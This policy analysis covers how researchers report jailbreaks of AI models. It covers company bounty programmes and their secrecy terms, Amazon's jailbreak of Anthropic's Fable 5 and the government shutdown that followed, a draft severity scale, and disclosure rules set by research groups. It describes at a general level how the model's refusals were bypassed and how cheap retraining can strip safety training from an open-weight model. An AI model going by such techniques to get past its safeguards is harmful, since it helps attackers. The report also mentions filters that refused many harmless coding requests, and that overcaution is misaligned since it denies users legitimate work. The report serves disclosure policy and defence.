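| Company and route | Jailbreaks covered | Secrecy | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety mailboxes | Any | Nothing to sign | Unclear, since the terms were written for software flaws |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Universal ones for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | NDA with no end date | Only with consent, even after a fix |
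| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Ones that unlock help with hacking | No NDA | Allowed once the date is agreed |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None, with case-by-case exceptions | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal ones that pass its biology test | NDA with no end date | Only with consent |
| Google, in-product tools | Individual harmful answers | None reported | No terms reported |
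| Meta | No route reported | None reported | No terms reported |
| SpaceXAI, safety mailbox | Any problem with a model's behaviour | None reported | No terms reported |

Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is the most open of these. Anthropic set it up on HackerOne after the US government intervened over the model in June. Anyone can submit a jailbreak and may report the same one to other companies, but Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to political pressure, because Anthropic applies much stricter terms to jailbreaks for weapons. The programme's focus on hacking may also contribute, since the security researchers who test hacking safeguards are used to publishing. The programme is evidence that a company can accept serious jailbreaks without an NDA.

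### Reports that went nowhere

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The report contained screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

*Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports a security researcher's related complaint about Anthropic. Working with staff from CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, the researcher found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked the report as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of the two again with the same prompts. The researcher says that it still worked and that Anthropic did not answer follow-up messages. This is one person's account. The jailbreak may work only some of the time, and it may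 have failed when Anthropic retested it.

These two cases can't show how often companies ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how many jailbreaks people report and how long each company takes to fix them, which would answer that question.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may have a legal motive for not responding. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer that documents its model's risks may be creating evidence for later negligence suits. This motive is plausible, although ignoring a report is a poor legal defence when the sender has kept a copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that a company has ignored a jailbreak for this reason, and they acknowledge that an understaffed or disorganised team would look the same from outside.

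When a company does respond, it usually judges the jailbreak's severity by its own unpublished criteria. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. A finding that counts as critical at one company may barely interest another. Users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants who have signed the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a common severity scale, but only for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

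### Secrecy with no end date

Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. A researcher who joined either programme might never be able to publish her paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements do not clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' models might be reported to only one of them.

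AI companies have a strong case for some secrecy. If a researcher published a jailbreak before the company blocked it, anyone could use it to get help with a weapon. Some of the material also stays dangerous after a fix. Any instructions the model gave for making a nerve agent would be just as useful to a poisoner, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model.

None of this requires hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept permanent secrecy for harmful answers and complete prompts. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period if no fix arrives, and to tell governments and other affected companies. That seems fair, and it would do the companies little harm beyond some embarrassment.

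Anthropic already follows stricter deadlines when it reports flaws to others. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it aims to publish details of serious flaws in other people's software after 30 days, and of lesser ones after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. When others report a software flaw to Anthropic, it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but they have to wait for its written confirmation, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it. Jailbreaks may well need longer than software flaws, but a longer default deadline would allow for that.

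Strict terms may also drive people away from the official routes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of accepting an NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when it may not pay them. Anthropic has acknowledged that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid route might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Nobody knows how many skilled people stay away, and the evidence so far is mostly a handful of online comments.

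### Why companies treat jailbreaks differently

Google gives the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks from its bug programmes. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a system built around individual patches is unsuitable. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policies: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently.

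The argument about sessions makes sense for ordinary security, where the main concern is one customer reading another's data. It doesn't hold when the user is the attacker and the victims have never used the chatbot.

Google's point about long-term work is stronger, because a company can't honestly promise to remove the underlying weakness in 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. Even if Google is right that a lasting solution will take years, its engineers still need examples to work from, and a filter might stop this jailbreak in the meantime. Google's argument is a good reason to make different promises for jailbreaks than for software flaws, but it's not a good reason to lack a channel for reporting them.

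The work of reviewing reports is probably a better reason for limiting what a programme accepts. People can produce jailbreaks in large numbers, and many only make a chatbot swear or repeat something a search engine would find. OpenAI excludes both kinds. Someone has to read every report, try to reproduce the attack and decide whether it matters, and reports about weapons require rare expertise. A company that promised to investigate every jailbreak might take longer to find the few that could help someone kill people.

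An AI company can reduce the burden of handling reports by accepting only severe cases. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks much like security flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and handles most other bad behaviour separately. Companies could make a similar distinction among the reports they receive, as long as the severe category covered more than one type of weapon.

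### Better programmes and legal protection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute have jointly advised companies on how to run bounty programmes, which pay for reports, and disclosure programmes, which accept them without paying. According to Professional Security, their advice, *From bugs to bypasses*, draws on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

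According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies recommend that a company define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. The company should also look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders, to avoid paying for flaws its own staff could have found. Finally, it should make reports easy to track and repeat, for example by giving each conversation a unique number and letting the researcher share a copy. An engineer can then use the number to open the exact exchange instead of trying to recreate it from screenshots.

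The agencies warned that handling reports could be expensive and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left open how public a programme should be and what to do about an attack that works on several companies' models. The principles are voluntary. OpenAI's biology bounty follows the advice on scope by limiting itself to five set questions, but this excludes most of what an outsider might find.

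Finding a jailbreak requires asking a model for harmful material, which breaks most developers' usage rules. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who do this in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of company disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

A safe harbour for software research may not protect someone testing a model, though. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, and it alone decides what qualifies. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether our researcher has any protection. The field for a standard AI safe harbour in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty is also blank. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so in this case she would need one from each of the five companies.

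Legislators could offer broader protection but have shown little sign of doing so. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by the disclosure advocates Disclose.io, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. Such research differs slightly from attacking a model's safeguards, but a researcher may well do both in the same project.

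### One report for every affected company

Even if all five companies had good programmes, our researcher would have to find five contacts, fill in five forms and negotiate five publication dates. In March 2025 a group of 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a common system. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises its main parts: a standard report form, legal wording that companies can adopt to protect researchers, bounties for flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected.

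Flaws often carry over between models with similar training data or designs, as Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A framework to report AI's flaws*, but many researchers currently tell only one company, or nobody. A shared reporting centre would help reports reach the other affected developers. It would also keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers had done about them.

A testing accident in 2026 shows what happens without a coordinator. In late July, the security company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regarded this as a single issue. The companies nevertheless disclosed it separately, with Google last. Staggered announcements would be more dangerous for a jailbreak, because the first could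 alert attackers to a weakness that the other companies had not yet blocked.

Some of the people behind the 2025 proposal have built part of it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers often don't know what to report or where. According to its lay summary, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. With the resulting tool, released on 1 July 2026, users answer a few simple questions to produce one report, which the tool can send to several recipients.

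One of those recipients is CERT/CC, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how it handles reports. A submitted report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system, where its analysts and a specialist AI team review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on the models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it, which would help companies that rely on someone else's model and might otherwise never hear of the problem.

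Few people can rely on this reporting tool yet. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it at its launch as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC can contact other companies, but it can't make them reply. Judging whether chemistry instructions from a model would work is also far outside its usual work.

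The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. If a researcher reached only Anthropic, Anthropic could in principle warn the other two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call on members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without those figures, researchers can't tell whether telling one member is enough.

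Barton-Cooper and Gleave's long-term proposal is an independent clearing house. Our researcher would prove her identity and send it her jailbreak once. Its staff would rate the jailbreak's severity on a published scale, with help from outside weapons specialists. They would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, she could publish with credit and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long each company took to fix them.

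Nobody has set up a central organisation to receive reports of attacks on AI models. It would solve most of the problems a researcher faces in reporting an attack, but it would also hold working attacks on every major model in one place, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would badly want to steal. If AI companies funded it, its staff could be reluctant to criticise them. Neither problem seems to rule the idea out, since the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS already guards sensitive protein-design data with the help of an endowment.

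It is less clear what the clearing house could do if a company ignored it. CERT/CC can publish a software flaw, which gives the vendor a reason to answer, but publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons would endanger the public more than the company. The clearing house could instead name the company and announce that it had left a severe jailbreak unfixed, without revealing the method, though attackers would still learn which model to try.

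## The Fable 5 report of June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon told Anthropic and the US government that its researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The government responded a day later with export controls that forced Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get from weaker models. But anyone who reports a jailbreak now has to consider that officials may hear of it and act before the developer has a fix.

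### From Amazon to the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

The UK AI Security Institute reported the first worrying finding. On the day of the release, its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on X that testers had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak but did not explain the method. Some people at first thought this finding had led to the shutdown, as in SiliconANGLE's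 *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The government was reacting to information from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based partly on information from two people familiar with Amazon. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found the jailbreak, and promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every company's most advanced models were a concern.

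At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name the companies. The Decoder reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross responded by calling a meeting of top White House officials.

On Friday morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic remembers a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic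 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. A lawyer at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because these powers weren't designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

It isn't known whether the White House requested the tests, although *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. As Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune, it is also unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. If the researchers began only after the release, Anthropic had the report for two days at most before officials heard of it.

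That is shorter than even Google's seven-day deadline for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, though Google's deadline governs publication and Amazon published nothing that week. Telling a government privately is compatible with coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic itself did so later in the year with its findings on encryption. This case was unusual because the government could take the product away from everyone, and did so before it and the developer had agreed on what the report showed.

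### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, explained the government's position on X on Saturday. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, he said a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails that separate the public model from the unrestricted one. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Officials then issued the order "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

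Anthropic denied that there was much to fix. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that Friday, describes "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would get through. It argued that recalling models over jailbreaks like this one would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

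In both accounts, Anthropic kept the model online after officials asked it to act. The accounts differ mainly on whether it had a fair chance to repair the flaw. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, it did not, since training a new filter later took about two weeks. A demand for a fix that afternoon would in practice have required Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic could still have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while the two sides examined the report. That would have been costly and might have set a bad precedent, but probably less so than what followed.

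Officials also had grievances unrelated to Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, though Sacks denied any connection.

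Semafor reported a more serious allegation, citing sources who said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Active misuse would be a good reason to hurry. But Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

So the report seems to have been the trigger but not the whole cause. This is uncomfortable for researchers, who can estimate how dangerous a jailbreak is but can hardly be expected to know about a company's relations with several government agencies.

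### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for Luta Security, the company she runs, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to find and repair them. With some manual work, they also produced scripts to test the repairs. Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

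She wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She argued that a model cannot repair a flaw without first finding it, and that defenders have to find, fix and test flaws every day. Stopping Fable 5 from doing this, she said, would make it worse at defence, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models that a US order could not restrict.

Around 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in a similar way. The letter is good evidence of how defenders use these models but weak evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic had also chosen her, although she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison,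 2026). Consulting her may have made matters worse, since the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios.

Moussouris's definition of a jailbreak is hard to accept. Most people use the word to mean getting past a safeguard, and the researchers did that when they got Fable 5 to do a task it had refused. Her stronger point is that the result was not very dangerous.

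Anthropic tested this over the next two weeks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many models less capable than Fable 5, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

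If these results are right, an attacker gained nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the comparison.

Testing with known and planted flaws is a reasonable way to show that a safeguard has failed, but it can't show whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find a subtle flaw that only a Mythos-class model could spot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. Officials had just learned of a gap between the public model and the restricted one, so they had some reason to want more than the company's assurance.

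Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June the company mentioned only the discovery of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it also acknowledged the exploit demonstration, but still described the whole finding as routine defensive work. Yet its own rules for Fable 5 classify exploit development as high-risk, and its filters are supposed to block it. The safeguards seem to have failed in that one case, even if the same code was available elsewhere.

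### The new filter and its cost

Senior Anthropic staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

In between, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

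The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning that its filters were set to refuse many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Users had complained about this before the shutdown.

Sacks had expected the problem to be easy to fix, while Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix it without weakening the model for defenders. Both were partly right, because Anthropic blocked the technique within weeks but did weaken the model for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and a variant might do better.

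The classifier may also do little to hinder attackers. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. A user may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. The classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to improve security. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown is harder to justify.

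### A draft scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Unlike CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, CJS measures what a jailbreak gives an attacker and how soon it could cause harm.

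Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
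| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other axes aren't scored. Otherwise, assessors may raise the total but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak exposed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon. This rule makes it harder for a company to understate an embarrassing finding, though the company could still score the four axes leniently.

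Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today scores zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0 on this scale, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. However, Anthropic proposed the scale while it was arguing this point. A deeper problem with the comparison is that, as several companies release models with similar abilities, each can cite the others' models as evidence that a jailbreak of its own adds nothing. A dangerous ability could then score zero because it had become common, even though attackers had gained a great deal from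 the models as a group.

The discoverability axis is directly relevant to the decision to publish. Suppose two researchers independently find the same jailbreak, and it gives attackers some real advantage. One reports it to the company and keeps it confidential, so it scores 0 for discoverability. The other posts it online, so it gets the full score and may move up a level.

Scoring public jailbreaks higher makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because more people can use them. But Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how to respond, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak confidentially might wait longer for a fix than one who publishes it. Assessors could raise the score to correct for this, but they aren't required to. A simple improvement would be to score each confidential report a second time as if it were already public, and use that score to set the deadline for a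 fix.

The draft also leaves little room for partial publication. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a competing proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, handles this better. It also has four axes: how widely a jailbreak works, whether it survives long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain it. The last axis distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt, so a researcher who described a jailbreak but withheld the prompt would get some credit.

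### Reporting a jailbreak after the shutdown

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks, which does not require a non-disclosure agreement. It also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would report significant jailbreaks to officials, share its new safeguards for testing, and take part in the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Researchers who report a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can therefore expect the US government to learn of it. That may get a dangerous flaw more attention, but some researchers will be wary of a process that could end in another shutdown.

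The day after the shutdown, Ma reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Murphy feared that AI companies would become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, since Anthropic's openness about Mythos seemed to have backfired. Anthropic has since promised to share more, but it did so while trying to get its products back, so its example is a poor guide to what other companies will volunteer.

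CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity before anyone chose a response. In June this would have quickly shown whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It would also have protected Anthropic from an exaggerated report, which matters because a company that reports a jailbreak may compete with the model's developer.

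The same process would "authorize public disclosure", but CNAS does not explain whether researchers would need that permission. If they did, the rule would be much stricter than software disclosure norms, under which vendors cannot veto publication. It would also need a deadline, or a busy agency could keep a finding secret by not reviewing it.

A second case soon suggested that severity alone does not determine how officials react. In July the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse*. A universal jailbreak is normally more serious than the narrow one Amazon reported, yet the model went on general release as the US government lifted its limits on access. The government may have had good reasons to treat the two cases differently, since an official had told Axios in June that it was worried only about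 models at or above Mythos's level. But an outside researcher could not have predicted which finding would take a model offline.

Shortly after Fable 5's release in June, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and later posted what were supposedly its hidden instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of the model's core safeguards. Anthropic doesn't treat revealing such instructions as a security risk, and publishes them itself.

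In July Pliny announced what he called a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the political climate. It is unclear whether he has released it since. This is one person's decision, and the jailbreak may be less powerful than he believes if nobody else can test it. If it works, keeping it from the public is sensible, but a researcher who also keeps a jailbreak from the developer for fear of causing another shutdown delays the fix.

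## Rules that research groups set for themselves

Research groups make most of their disclosure decisions in private, before a conference reviewer or a company sees the work. A few groups have published rules for what they release and whom they tell first. These rules give good reasons for withholding dangerous details, but most give outsiders little way to check whether a group withheld details because they were dangerous.

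### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Version 1.0 of the disclosure policy from Transluce, an evaluation non-profit, is dated 27 August 2026. Transluce wants to warn developers early where a warning is likely to reduce harm, while staying free to publish its findings. How much warning a developer gets depends on whether Transluce classes the problem as a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw.

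Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, most people agree that it is undesirable, it gives malicious actors real help in doing concrete harm soon, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards qualify. Transluce's examples are universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that help with hacking or biological attacks.

Transluce normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. It generally publishes within 60 days if the system is already in public use, which is longer than CERT/CC's 45 days for software flaws and shorter than Google's 90. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could share the weakness. The secrecy agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise do not clearly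 allow such warnings.

Transluce does not guarantee developers advance notice of behavioural flaws, which range from flattering users to the sexual grooming of minors. It decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, early publication helps families choose a safer product and is of very little use to criminals.

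Transluce's policy allows several exceptions. The group may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as those that help someone make a chemical weapon, especially where nobody can patch the model. To protect its tests, it may also withhold some attack prompts and use them later to check whether a fix works on more than the published examples. Finally, it may accept a developer's secrecy terms in return for special access, and then it promises only to try to follow the spirit of the policy.

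Transluce may give no warning to developers that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers, or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. The second group is probably large, since many AI companies have no reporting channel. The threat of publication without warning may persuade some companies to adopt a safe harbour. But if Transluce published a serious jailbreak this way, the people at risk would include many who had never used the company's product. Shortening the notice for developers with a bad record seems better than skipping it.

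### A jailbreak and a retraining attack under the policy

Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak for Alder, a hosted model, and tells its developer on 2 March. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so it doesn't have to decide whether a jailbreak has a specific fix, which is debatable. Alder's developer therefore has until about 1 May.

If the developer blocks the jailbreak in April, Transluce can publish a description, the success rates and some examples. It would withhold a few prompts for retesting, as well as any weapons instructions that Alder produced. If the developer does nothing, Transluce publishes anyway, but it can still leave out the working prompts as an information hazard, so that the public would learn that Alder is vulnerable but not how to exploit it.

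Now suppose the team finds that $50 of computing is enough to remove the safety training from Birch, an open-weight model. No fix can reach the downloaded copies, so the attack doesn't qualify as a security vulnerability. It counts as a behavioural flaw, like flattery, although it may be at least as dangerous as the jailbreak. Birch's developer is therefore not entitled to 60 days' notice. Notice would do little anyway except help the developer harden the next version.

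The case-by-case factors favour publishing early, because anyone choosing a model needs to know how easily Birch's refusals can be removed. The information-hazard exception favours leaving out the training data, the altered weights and the exact procedure. Transluce could send these to Birch's developer in confidence. The resulting paper would closely resemble the one by Lermen and colleagues on Llama 2.

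Another evaluator could apply the same factors and release more. Transluce doesn't say who makes these decisions, and it sets no date for reconsidering what it has withheld.

### The standard behind Transluce's policy

Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI systems. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover (requirement 5.4). Developers can then look up how long they will have before an evaluator makes a vulnerability public, and readers can tell when an evaluator breaks its own rules.

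The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, issued AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it was meeting a rule it had helped make. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including the evaluation group METR, the think tank RAND and SecureBio, and says the European AI Office endorsed key provisions.

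AEF-1 also covers an evaluator's freedom to work and report. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), evaluators need enough model access, computing power and time, and they must control the scope, methods and presentation of results.

SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds information about biological hazards, which it identifies from a set list or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. When it redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

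### Navaie's ladder and review committee

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) sets out a much more detailed procedure and proposes a code of eight principles. Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, starts from the assumption that alignment researchers should release their code, data and models. A group that wants to withhold something chooses a level on a "disclosure ladder" and has to justify the choice to a committee. The last column applies the ladder to the invented attack on Birch.

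| Level | What the group releases | For the attack on Birch |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, results, evaluation process and any data it may lawfully share | The complete attack |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, minus dangerous prompts, weights or attack details | Success rates and cost, but no recipe |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | The recipe, to a laboratory that will repeat the test |
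| L3: delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now, the material later | The recipe, once the risk has fallen or a defence exists |

The ladder has no level for permanent secrecy, and every restriction needs a review date or a condition that triggers review. This works well for a hosted model, because the developer may fix the flaw. For Birch, the condition might never be met, and a committee would have to keep renewing the restriction.

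At a minimum, the committee consists of the project's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert in the subject. It completes and signs a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible that is, and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, pooling the data or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. which level of the ladder applies
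5. when, or under what condition, to reconsider

Under Navaie's rule, any missing part of the form is reason enough to refuse the restriction. The rule is meant to stop researchers from writing "information hazard" without further explanation. Read literally, though, it could make a working attack public because somebody forgot to fill in a date. It would be safer to hold the material until the form is complete.

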